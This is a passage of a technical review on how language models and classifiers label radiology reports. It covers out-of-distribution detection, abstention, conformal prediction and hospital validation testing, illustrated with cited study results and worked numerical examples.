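The critical-findings program of Banerjee and colleagues missed a much larger share of critical reports at Mayo than at Emory. Applied Radiology's *Study Finds GPT-4 Can Reliably Flag Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a study led by Ish Talati at Stanford in which GPT-4 showed no such drop in recall. The prompt included five example reports. On test reports from the same collection as the development data, GPT-4 had a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 86.9%. On chest X-ray reports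 from Stanford, precision fell to 82.6% but recall rose to 98.3%.

These percentages are consistent with GPT-4 catching 73 of 84 critical findings in the first set and 57 of 58 in the second, with 8 and 12 false alarms respectively. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, did worse on both sets, but its recall also rose on the Stanford reports, from 77.4% to 93.1%. This suggests that critical findings were easier to identify in the Stanford reports, perhaps because they covered only one kind of scan. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4 could handle reports from another source, but it doesn't rule out that the change of source hurt its performance.

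Recognising a recommendation for another scan seems easier still. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.969 on Boston chest X-ray reports from outside the developers' institution, according to *Large scale evaluation of machine learning models in identifying follow-up recommendations*.

Results on chest X-ray labelling are less favourable. In the ChestPheNoT comparison, Qwen2.5-7B with one example scored well below CheXbert. Fine-tuning a small model may let it match CheXbert but not beat it. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (2025), Abdullah and Kim fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on Boston reports. On 687 other Boston reports, its average F1 was 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert, which had no local training. Both Qwen models are tiny by current standards, and neither result shows how a 2026 model would perform with a careful prompt.

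### Privacy, cost and changes of version

A large language model can run on a hospital's own computers or on a company's servers. Running it locally keeps patient text inside the hospital, and some data agreements require something close to this. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues note that the rules for the Boston reports allow cloud models only under a particular setup. The six-hospital study avoided the issue by running its script where the reports were stored. The Chinese team used a cloud service, but first removed names, dates and other identifying details. Removing these details is harder in free-text comments, because a clinician can put a name anywhere. None of these studies measured how often identifying details were missed.

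Cloud charges are small. The Chinese team estimated them at $0.00035 to $0.00347 per report, or about $3.50 to $35 a day for a department that produces 10,000 reports daily. This leaves out staff, maintenance and connecting the model to hospital systems. Cost can still affect accuracy, as it did when Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues chose very short answers because longer reasoning was impractical for 227,827 reports and 13 findings.

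A new model version can change results even when the prompt and reports stay the same. In San Francisco, average accuracy rose from 0.844 with Llama 3 to 0.910 with Llama 3.1 70B, but Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues warn that a different model may need the prompt to be tuned again. A hospital that runs its own model can decide when to switch. With a cloud service, the company may replace the model without changing its name, and the hospital might notice only when its results change.

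No study here measured the effect of such a silent replacement. It would probably be hard to spot, since the two Mayo figures for Llama 3.1 70B differ by 3.2 points even though no change of version is listed. *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports*, a study of several Japanese institutions, usefully specified dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and ran each test three times so that readers could separate chance variation from a difference between models.

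### Standard wording at the source

Standardisation is meant to remove unfamiliar wording before a report reaches any labeller. The most direct method is structured reporting, in which the person who saw the image chooses the category, so no program has to infer it from a phrase.

Templates haven't replaced free text in chest imaging. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite research in which many radiologists found structured reporting rigid and slower than prose. They also point out that radiologists must consider several structures together when reading a chest X-ray, which is awkward when the report lists organs separately. At Basel, chest X-ray reports varied as much after the switch to templates as before.

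A template can also lose information permanently. If it offers only "present" or "absent" for a doubtful shadow and has no comment box, the radiologist cannot record the doubt. With free text, a better program could still interpret the radiologist's wording later.

Another method leaves the radiologist's wording unchanged and maps its terms to a standard vocabulary, such as RadLex from the Radiological Society of North America. A mapping program finds a phrase such as "enlarged heart", looks up the standard concept and stores that concept's code. "Cardiomegaly" gets the same code, so the next program has to handle only one code for both terms.

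The program still has to recognise "enlarged heart". Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues say that older mapping tools do worse than newer methods partly because they depend on keyword lists and handle complex or badly written sentences poorly. An abbreviation may also have two possible codes. "PE" can mean a pulmonary embolism or a pleural effusion, and a mapper that picks the wrong one produces a standard term for a condition the patient doesn't have. Even a correct code for a finding doesn't record whether the radiologist affirmed, denied or doubted it.

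### Rewriting free text into fields

A language model can take over filling in a template. *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology*, a review, found only ten studies on this up to March 2024, all of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Delbrouck and colleagues later used GPT-4 to rewrite chest X-ray reports from Boston and Stanford on a large scale. They instructed it to use only eight headings for the findings, such as "Pleura", "Cardiovascular" and "Other", to delete sentences containing names or dates, and to leave out comparisons with earlier scans. Three GPT models then labelled each statement in the rewritten reports, and the team kept a label if at least two of them assigned it.

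A comment can get lost in this process, as in this invented example: "Faint edge at left apex, new since 3 March, probably a skin fold. Repeat film if breathless." A faint edge at the top of the lung can be a sign of a pneumothorax, but a skin fold can look the same. Suppose the form has a field for pneumothorax, with the options "present", "absent" and "uncertain", and a field for other remarks.

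| What the rewriting program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes the first sentence because it contains a date | The advice to repeat the film remains, without a reason |
| Records pneumothorax as present | A false alarm |
| Records pneumothorax as absent | The radiologist's caution disappears |
| Records pneumothorax as uncertain | The doubt survives, but not the likely explanation |
| Copies the comment into "Other" | Nothing is lost, but the next program still has to interpret free text |

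"Uncertain" is probably the best of the fixed options, but it doesn't distinguish a likely skin fold from a likely pneumothorax, and a clinician would act differently on each.

The team similarly discarded real statements that had no label after the labelling step, which removed 56,119 of 1,562,277 (3.6%). Some of these may have been meaningless fragments. But a statement could also end up without a label because the three models disagreed on it, so the rule may have removed unusual wording more often than ordinary wording.

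Other statements got a label that didn't fit. A sample screen from the team's reviewing tool shows two statements about increased opacity in the lungs, both labelled "No Finding". The tool filled in labels from the GPT models' answers before a radiologist checked them. The list of conditions includes specific kinds of opacity, such as "perihilar airspace opacity", but plain "lung opacity" appears only as a heading above them. The models may have had no suitable label for statements that didn't specify the kind of opacity.

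Five radiologists reviewed samples of the rewritten reports. They changed 56% of the 233 impressions and 70% of the 233 findings sections. Many edits were small and some were surely matters of style, so these figures aren't error rates. But one edit cut four numbered conclusions to one.

Standardised text also did little to help an existing labeller, CheXbert. Delbrouck and colleagues ran it on the rewritten statements and on the original full reports, and scored its labels against the reviewed ones in two ways. Its F1 was 0.65 on the statements and 0.62 on the full reports by one method, and 0.50 and 0.56 by the other. Their own encoder, trained on rewritten statements, scored 0.84 and 0.86 on such statements by the same two methods, but 0.58 and 0.70 on the original reports. Part of that drop would occur anyway, because a full report contains more findings than a single statement. Still,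 a labeller trained on standardised text may do poorly without the rewriting program.

Rewriting moves the difficult step, interpreting unfamiliar wording, to an earlier program. Suppose a labeller gets 92% of original comments right and 98% of correctly rewritten ones, and can't undo rewriting errors. If the rewriting program gets 97% right, the combined accuracy is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%, which is better than labelling the originals. If it gets only 90% right, the combined accuracy is about 88%, which is worse. The break-even point is about 94%. The rewriting program is most likely to fall below that on unusual comments, which are the reason for using it. The dictionary-based rewriting in *PSF-Med* had this weakness.

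An error at this step is also harder to notice. A careful reader of "Faint edge at left apex, probably a skin fold" can see that a judgement is needed. Once this is rewritten as "Pneumothorax: absent", it looks like any other entry, and nothing in it would lead the labeller to treat it differently.

Such errors can be corrected if the hospital keeps the original text beside the fields. A clinician who doubts an entry can then read what the radiologist wrote, as the reviewers in the study of Delbrouck and colleagues could. The rewriting program can also copy out the passage that supports each entry, as ChestPheNoT does for its labels. A simple search can then confirm that the passage appears in the report and list any sentences that no entry used. In the invented example, that list would contain the sentence about the faint edge if the program had deleted it. The search wouldn't catch a sentence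 that the program used but misinterpreted, so someone would still have to compare a sample of entries with their sources. Keeping the originals also lets the hospital process them again when it changes models.

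## Can a system tell when wording is unfamiliar?

A program that could recognise unfamiliar wording could pass the report to a person instead of labelling it. *Second opinion needed*, an article on uncertainty in medical machine learning, argues for this ability and notes that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 lack it. Researchers have proposed several scores for detecting unfamiliar text, and some work well on film reviews and news. Hardly anyone seems to have tested them on radiology reports, though, and a program can still label unfamiliar text correctly.

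### Scores for unfamiliar text

The simplest score is the model's top probability, the probability of the answer it chose. A low value may mean the text is unfamiliar, but unfamiliar text can also get a high value. In the earlier softmax example, the top probability was 0.93 for an ordinary comment with scores of 4, 1, 0 and −1, and also for a strange comment with every score 10 lower.

The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards, namely how high the scores are overall:

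$$E = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is 4.07 for the ordinary comment and −5.93 for the strange one. It identifies strange text only when that text lowers the classifier's scores. The French report with three denials of pneumothorax scored +8 in the invented classifier, far above the +2 for a plain "pneumothorax", so its energy score would make the report look unusually familiar.

*Mahalanobis distance* uses the numbers inside the model instead of its answers. An encoder turns each report into a list of numbers, $x$. Developers calculate the average list for the training reports, $\mu$, and a table called the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The squared distance of a new report is then

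$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Suppose the list has only two numbers, which average zero and vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre, but $d^2$ is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The first number often differs from its average by 2, whereas a difference of 2 in the second number is four standard deviations. In practice the list has hundreds of numbers, and developers usually calculate a separate centre for each label.

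*Perplexity* needs a second model, a language model trained to predict the next word in the training reports. It measures how poorly that model predicts a new text of $T$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If every word had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Because the formula averages over the text, a long report can have a low perplexity even if it contains a strange comment. For example, if 95 words of a 100-word report have a probability of 0.5 and a five-word comment has a probability of 0.001 per word, the comment alone has a perplexity of 1,000, but the whole report has a perplexity of only 2.7. A report with no odd comment but slightly looser wording, where every word has a probability of 0.35, would score 2.9. Scoring each sentence separately therefore makes more sense for free-text comments.

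### Results on general text

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-controlled comparison. It covers three kinds of encoder, trained on film reviews, newsgroup posts or short questions and then given text from other collections. The results are averaged over 1,440 combinations of model, data and training run. AUC measures how well each score ranks texts from other collections as more unusual than ordinary texts, which come from the same collection as the training data. The last column shows how many ordinary texts the score wrongly flags when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the texts from other collections.

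| Score | AUC | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.897 | 45.5% |
| Energy | 0.899 | 44.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.938 | 19.8% |
| TRUSTED, the team's own method | 0.970 | 15.4% |

TRUSTED averages the outputs of all the encoder's layers. It then checks whether the new text lies near the middle or the edge of the training texts, measured along many random directions.

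A detector with an AUC of 0.938 could still raise mostly false alarms in a hospital. If 50 of 1,000 reports were unfamiliar and the same detection and false-alarm rates applied, Mahalanobis distance would catch about 48 of them but also flag 188 ordinary reports. Only about one in five flagged reports would be unfamiliar, compared with about one in ten using top probability.

The results also depended on details a developer could easily overlook. Colombo and colleagues got an AUC of 0.938 when they measured Mahalanobis distance in the encoder's last internal layer, but 0.717 when they measured it on the final scores for each label. The classifiers stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps, and further training made the detection scores worse in nearly every case.

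The choice of text matters even more. *SELFOOD* (Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues, 2023) tested top probability on four collections of text. With a BERT model trained to sort newspaper articles by topic, top probability separated those articles from Yelp reviews with an AUC of 0.992. With a BERT model trained to predict the ratings of Yelp reviews, it separated the reviews from the newspaper articles with an AUC of only 0.634, and from questions about climate with an AUC of 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart, so the model was often unsure about ordinary reviews too.

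Mekala and colleagues propose training the classifier to rank texts with a given label above texts without it. This raised the AUC from 0.486 to 0.979 with BERT, but lowered it from 0.782 to 0.732 on the same pair with RoBERTa. They also warn that a model trained this way may not be a good classifier, so a hospital might need one model to label reports and another to detect unusual ones.

### Results on medical data

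The test closest to radiology reports used short clinical descriptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models plausible complaints that fit none of the available categories, such as a migraine when the options covered other conditions. Ideally, a model would spread its probability evenly over the options. *Entropy* measures this spread, with a maximum of 2.58 bits for six options and 1 bit for an even split between two. The models' raw scores gave an entropy of only 1.0 to 2.1 bits, while one version of the paper's proposed method reached about 2.5.

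Those figures cover only the complaints that fitted no category. High entropy is a useful warning only if entropy is low on ordinary descriptions, since a model with high entropy on every description would score just as well. The test also used unfamiliar conditions rather than familiar conditions described in unfamiliar words.

The epilepsy study by Xie and colleagues offers some indirect support for distance scores, because the notes their models classified correctly tended to be more like the training notes. But they only compared groups of notes after the models had classified them, and didn't test whether a distance cut-off could pick out the errors. There seem to be very few published tests, if any, of energy, Mahalanobis distance or perplexity on radiology reports.

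Medical tests on other kinds of data have had mixed results:

- In Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, many methods could tell a chest X-ray from a picture of something else or from an X-ray taken at the wrong angle. None was clearly better than chance at recognising chest X-rays that showed a disease absent from training.
- Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained image models on chest X-rays without support devices and tested them on X-rays with pacemakers. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.571 in the last hidden layer and 0.751 in the best layer. The best layer was a different one when the unfamiliar images were of women instead of pacemakers.
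- Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, used tables of intensive care measurements. The best method picked out COVID-19 patients with an AUC above 0.9, while three others managed only something above 0.7.

None of these figures can replace a test on text, because a pacemaker changes one patch of an image, while rewording a comment may change every word without changing the meaning. But the method Zadorozhny and colleagues used would also work for text. They kept a whole group of patients out of the training data and then checked whether the detector flagged them. A radiology team could do the same with all the reports by one author, or all those that use a certain abbreviation.

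### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

Even a system that detected all unfamiliar wording would not detect errors perfectly. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) shows this most clearly. It compares perplexity with top probability and reports how the classifier's accuracy changes. It also separates changes of style or subject that leave the possible answers the same from changes that introduce answers the classifier has never learned. Some of its results are below. In the sentence-pair task, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

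| Training text | New text | AUC, perplexity | AUC, top probability | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Business reviews | Film reviews | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| Sentence pairs | Sentence pairs from another source | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | No right answer available |

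In the first row, perplexity identified the business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on them than on the film reviews it was trained on. Sending them all to a person would have wasted time. Top probability was close to chance at identifying them, which is arguably the better result, because the model gave its answers high probability and was usually right. In the third row, accuracy fell by 22.6 points, but perplexity separated the texts slightly less well than in the first.

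Perplexity did worse than top probability in the last row, where the style was familiar and only the topics were new. A new house style at another hospital is more like the first three rows, and a finding outside the labeller's list is more like the last, so one score is unlikely to be best for both.

The same two problems arise with radiology comments. These examples use cases from earlier sections:

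| Comment | Does it look unusual? | Does the program get it right? | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cariomegaly", read by the BERT version of CheXbert | Yes | Yes | Wasted reading time |
| "(–) PTX", read by a labeller that doesn't know the symbol | Yes | No | Prevents an error |
| "- pneumothorax" at a hospital where a dash means "absent", read by a labeller from one where it only starts a line | No | No | No warning appears |

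In the last row, every character is common in the training reports and only the meaning has changed, so no score based on the text alone can detect the change. Detecting it requires someone who knows the local convention. Arora and colleagues found that both kinds of score also generally failed to flag collections of sentences designed to mislead classifiers, partly because the classifiers were confident for the wrong reasons and partly because repeated words made the text easier to predict.

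A distance score can also miss words that are plainly new. The invented bag-of-words classifier made its error because it has no number for "resolved". For the same reason, "Pneumothorax has resolved" and "Pneumothorax" have the same representation and so the same distance score. Modern encoders represent unknown words, but training for a task may still teach them to ignore differences that turn out to matter. Perplexity avoids this problem because the second model predicts every word.

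### Passing reports to a person

*Abstention* means a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Suppose a program labels 1,000 reports and makes 50 errors. If the 100 most unusual reports contain 30 of those errors, passing them to a person leaves 20 errors in the other 900 reports, or 2.2%. The table assumes that a person needs two minutes per report and makes no mistakes. The 38 errors in the bottom row are also invented.

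| Reports passed on | Errors among them | Errors left | Error rate in the rest | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | None |
| 100 chosen at random | 5 | 45 | 5.0% | 3 h 20 min |
| The 100 most unusual | 30 | 20 | 2.2% | 3 h 20 min |
| The 200 most unusual | 38 | 12 | 1.5% | 6 h 40 min |

Checking the first 100 unusual reports took just under 7 minutes of reading per error found, and the system had already got 70 of them right. Checking the next 100 took 25 minutes per error. At a department with 10,000 reports a day, checking a tenth of them would take 33 hours daily, which is full-time work for about four people. That might be worthwhile for a pager system that could miss a bleed in the brain, but hardly for assembling a research database.

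A study of clinical notes summarised by Stanford Health Care measured this trade-off. Its classifiers extracted facts about cancer patients and abstained on between 5% of notes and, for the glioblastoma classifier, 43%. On the notes the glioblastoma classifier did classify, its specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it classified correctly) rose from 0.79 to 0.96, and its sensitivity (recall) rose from 0.94 to 0.96. Judging from the published rates, errors fell from about 11% of all notes to about 4% of those it classified. A person would still have to read the other 43%, and the classifier would have been right on roughly four out of five of those.

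To choose a sensible cut-off, a hospital needs to know how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 should be right. Developers can often correct an overconfident model by dividing all its scores by a constant, the *temperature*, which they choose using labelled reports kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 1, 0 and −1 become 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the top probability drops from 0.93 to 0.69.

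Temperature scaling brings the model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy on average, but it does little to identify which answers are wrong. With only two possible labels, it can't change how the reports rank by certainty, so the 100 least certain reports stay the same. The right temperature for ordinary reports may also be wrong for reports with unfamiliar wording, on which the model is less accurate.

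A developer can instead train a separate rule for when to abstain. One version of *DeepTag*, a program that assigns 42 diagnosis codes to veterinary notes, learns when to abstain from the program's confidence in all 42 codes. A fixed cut-off would be a poor choice if the program were overconfident. The learned rule can allow for overconfidence, but only in patterns of confidence that appeared in its training notes.

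A prompt can offer a language model "I don't know" as an answer, but models don't always choose it when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered medical questions with the option to abstain and some worked examples. When the researchers altered the questions, its accuracy fell from 62% to 46%, but its abstention rate rose only from 1% to 10%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, given no examples, abstained slightly less often on the altered questions (39%) than on the originals (41%).

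Training a model to abstain may help less than it appears to. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the gains came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to withhold them. A hospital comparing two systems should therefore check which errors each one lets through, as well as how many.

When a system abstains, it can ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician, and *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes between the two. If a comment contains only "?PE", another reader may be no more able than the program to tell whether it means an embolism or an effusion, so asking the author would be more useful. If the comment is clear but oddly worded, any radiologist can interpret it.

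### Repeated answers and quoted evidence

A program can also ask a language model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. *RadFlag* (Zhang and Sambara, 2024) applies this to models that write reports from X-rays. It generates several reports for the same image with different amounts of randomness, then uses a language model to find claims that the other reports don't consistently support. The method needs no access to the model's internal numbers, so it also works with commercial models available only through a web service. A program that reads reports could similarly label each report several times and keep the majority answer.

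Voting makes a model's more likely answer win even more often, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right label 70% of the time and its answers vary independently, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority is wrong 84% of the time if an unfamiliar phrase leads the model to the wrong label 70% of the time. A model may misread a local abbreviation absent from its training data in the same way on every attempt, and five identical wrong answers can be mistaken for certainty. Rewording the comment between attempts might expose some of these errors, but the rewording program would first have to interpret the comment correctly.

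A program can also quote the words that support each label, mainly to save reading time. If someone can check a quoted sentence in 15 seconds, the 100 flagged reports in the earlier example take 25 minutes instead of more than three hours. The program can also score just the quoted sentence for unfamiliarity, so that a strange comment isn't averaged with the rest of the report.

A missed finding, however, has no quote to check. For example, if a labeller doesn't recognise "collapsed lung" and leaves pneumothorax blank, it quotes nothing. Reviewers can find false alarms and wrongly denied findings from the quotes alone, but they have to read the full report to find omissions.

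### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, illustrates it with a model that assigns a disease to a clinical report. For a guarantee of 90%, a common version works like this:

1. Developers take labelled reports that the model hasn't trained on, say 99 of them. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
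2. They sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new report, the program lists every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If a comment gets probabilities of 0.55 for "present", 0.35 for "uncertain", 0.08 for "absent" and 0.02 for "blank", the set contains "present" and "uncertain". A program could accept sets with one label and pass the rest on.

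The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets, but only if the new report comes from the same source as the other 99. In that case, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If new reports contain wording that the 99 didn't, the model will tend to give their correct labels lower probabilities. More of their numbers will then lie above 0.85, and the sets will leave out the correct label more than 10% of the time.

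The invented classifier shows how this can go wrong. It assigned "Pneumothorax has resolved" a probability of 0.88 that a pneumothorax was present and 0.12 that it was not. With the same cut-off of 0.15, the set would contain only "present". A single label normally indicates a safe case, so the program would accept the error without passing it to anyone for review.

The guarantee is an average over all reports, so the sets can miss the right label much more often for rare comments, even when the calibration reports include those comments in the right proportion. Suppose 95% of reports are routine and their sets include the right label 93% of the time. If the other 5% have unusual comments and their sets include the right label only 33% of the time, the overall figure is still 90%. A hospital could calibrate separately on reports with unusual comments, but it would first have to find and label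 enough of them.

The method also depends on what developers count as a right answer, which is harder to define when a model writes whole sentences. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) generates sets of draft radiology reports and aims for at least one acceptable draft in each set. It can also mark individual sentences as reliable. For example, it might mark "Cardiomegaly is moderate" but not a sentence about mild edema in the same draft.

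*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested that method and a newer one, SCOPE-Gen, on 97 chest X-ray studies with ten drafts each. For calibration, a draft counted as acceptable if its CheXbert labels matched those of the original report with an F1 of at least 0.4. Radiologists then judged the drafts against the images. The target was an acceptable draft in 70% of sets. SCOPE-Gen reached 67% to 68% with about five drafts per set. The older method reached 75% to 76%, but its sets contained nearly all ten drafts, so the radiologist would still have to read almost everything.

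At a lower target, one setting of the older method returned all ten drafts every time, and 77% of the sets contained an acceptable one. For the other 23% of studies, no way of choosing among the ten drafts could have found an acceptable one.

The CheXbert scores were a poor substitute for the radiologists' judgement. Their correlation with it was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.70 for GREEN, a measure designed to count clinically significant errors. CheXbert counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each. It also penalises a draft for mentioning something the original report left out, which is a problem because the radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable. Those 97 were the studies the radiologists had time to annotate, not a random sample, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

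## How can a hospital test for these failures and watch for new ones?

A published score or a conformal guarantee applies only to reports like those used to produce it, so a hospital needs to test report-reading software on its own reports. It also needs to repeat the test, because doctors, templates and software versions change.

### A test on local reports

The basic test uses a random sample of recent reports from the kinds of scans the software will handle. Two local readers label each report without seeing the software's answers, and a third settles disagreements. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving readers exactly the text that the program receives. Readers who can also open the patient's earlier notes will resolve ambiguities that the program cannot, so its score will understate how well it handles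 the report itself.

Patterson and colleagues also suggest sampling each specialty, site and period separately where the language varies, since a simple random sample may include few reports from a small clinic. The hospital can then break down the results by author, type of scan and section of the report. One radiologist's shorthand may cause most of the errors, or the program may do well on impressions but badly on addenda.

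A separate *challenge set* covers rare or awkward wordings. Local radiologists can list the abbreviations, symbols and dictation errors they know of, and someone can search the archive for real examples. The set should include reports where a finding is present, absent or uncertain, because a program that always answers "absent" would get every "(–) PTX" right. Reworded versions of the same report, as in the paraphrase tests described earlier, can supply wordings the search doesn't find.

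The hospital shouldn't combine the two scores, because the random sample is used to estimate how often the software makes mistakes in routine use, while the challenge set is used to identify wordings that cause them.

Test data can contain too many positive reports, as happened with an alert system at Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital health system based in Chicago. The alert system went live in December 2020 and notified doctors when a report recommended follow-up for a finding in the lungs or adrenal glands. About 90% of the first reports that nurses labelled contained no such finding, so the team searched for more that did. In the end, 17% of the labelled reports were positive.

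On 10,916 test reports, the system found 57% of the 123 adrenal findings, with a specificity of 98.5%. This implies about 70 true alerts and 162 false ones. If adrenal findings were half as common in daily use, there would be about 35 true alerts and still more than 160 false ones. Northwestern Medicine suspended the adrenal alerts in February 2021 because of false positives. The team suspects that the extra positive reports made the test results look too good, and doesn't mention unfamiliar wording as a cause.

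### What a small sample can miss

Northwestern Medicine had first tried 14 search patterns, which worked perfectly on the 200 reports the team had used to write them. This showed only that the patterns fitted those reports. On the 10,916 labelled reports, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 82%. Some patterns failed because of misspellings or extra sentences between a finding and its recommended follow-up.

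Even a fair test can be too small. Suppose software finds 45 of 50 true cases, a recall of 90%. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the software finds 45 of 50 true cases ($\hat{p} = 0.9$, $n = 50$), the 95% confidence interval ($z = 1.96$) runs from about 79% to 96%. The software might therefore miss anywhere from one case in 25 to one in five. Finding 450 of 500 cases would narrow the interval to 87–92%. Because $n$ counts true cases, not all reports, a hospital needs about 2,500 reports to get 50 cases of pneumothorax if 2% of reports describe one.

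Labelling every report that the software flags but only a sample of the rest saves labour when measuring precision, but it gives a very unstable estimate of recall. Suppose the software flags 60 of 5,000 reports, and 45 of the flags are right. Readers then check 500 of the other 4,940 reports and find one missed case. Scaled up, that suggests about 10 missed cases and a recall of 82%. If they had found none, the estimate would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 69%.

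Rare phrases are even harder to test. If a phrase occurs in one report per 1,000, a random sample of 500 reports has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no examples. A sample needs about 3,000 reports to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one example is too little to show how reliably the software handles the phrase. Even if readers search the archive, find 20 examples, and the software handles all of them correctly, its true success rate on that phrase could still be as low as 84%.

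Patterson and colleagues describe a common rule, which is to keep labeling training reports until no new concepts or wordings appear. The rule makes sense for common wording, but a team could easily stop before it encounters a one-in-1,000 phrase.

### Scores that reward a familiar style

A hospital can test a labeller by comparing its labels with people's labels. Software that drafts or rewrites whole reports is harder to test, because two good reports can use different words. Developers often use automatic scores for how closely a machine-written report matches a radiologist's, but those scores may also depend on writing style.

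*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested seven scores on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote every report in the style of the Boston collection, then added a few errors to a copy of the rewrite to imitate the output of an imperfect report-writing model. Each score compared this faulty copy with the radiologist's original and with the error-free rewrite. The original and the error-free rewrite were meant to have the same content, so a good score should have given nearly the same result both times.

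The table gives five of the seven scores. The middle columns show averages for the US hospital. The last column shows each score's correlation with doctors' error counts when the originals were used, as a range across all six hospitals. A positive correlation means that reports with worse scores tended to be those in which doctors counted more errors.

| Score | Compared with the original | Compared with the rewrite | Correlation with doctors |
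|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (shared short runs of words) | 0.24 | 0.74 | −0.48 to −0.20 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | 0.49 | 0.87 | −0.28 to 0.17 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.66 | 0.78 | −0.06 to 0.45 |
| RadGraph-F1 (shared findings and relations) | 0.44 | 0.71 | −0.27 to 0.21 |
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 (lines needing correction, so lower is better) | 4.88 | 4.58 | 0.34 to 0.60 |

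Six of the seven scores were significantly better at every hospital when the style matched. The exception was FineRadScore, in which GPT-4 compares the reports line by line. It was also better for the rewrite at all six hospitals, but by no more than a third of a line.

The design exaggerates the effect of style. GPT-4 was told to change only a few lines of the rewrite and leave the others unchanged, so the faulty report and the rewrite shared whole sentences. A real model that had learned the Boston style would rarely match a radiologist's report word for word.

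The disagreement with doctors is more worrying, because it can lead a hospital to choose the worse model. In one Australian case, a report put a catheter and a chest drain on the wrong side and added a pneumothorax. A doctor counted six errors, but the report's BLEU-2 score was 0.42, above that hospital's average of 0.23. Another report had only one error but scored 0.09, partly because it spelled out normal findings that the radiologist had left out.

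With 40 reports per hospital, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.3 either way, so most of the small negative values can't be distinguished from zero. FineRadScore did best, and using the rewritten reports raised its correlation with the doctors' error counts at five of the six hospitals. But GPT-4 had also written the faulty reports, which may have given that score an advantage. Only two doctors counted the errors.

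In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether a score penalises a wrong diagnosis more than a change of wording. They used fixed rules to edit reports of lower-spine MRI scans and compared each edited report with the original. On their scale, an identical report scores 100 and random words score 0.

| Change to the report | Example | Drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
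| Paraphrase | "small" becomes "minor" | 6.6% |
| Added or repeated text | "This concludes the MRI report." | 11.5% |
| Reversed negation | "no evidence of" becomes "evidence of" | 6.6% |
| Wrong location | "L4-L5" becomes "L5-S1" | 5.3% |
| Different term | "disc bulge" becomes "disc herniation" | 5.5% |

BERTScore fell no more when an edit changed a finding from absent to present than when it replaced a few words with synonyms. The score averages over all the words in a report, so the drops also depend on how many words each edit changed. This is still a flaw in the score, because a single word can reverse a diagnosis.

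The last row is hard to interpret because Palau and colleagues call these swaps diagnostic errors in their main text but say in their supplement that the swaps preserve meaning. The word list contains both kinds. "Stenosis" and "narrowing" are close to synonyms, but a bulging disc and a herniated disc are different findings. The results for negation and location don't have this problem.

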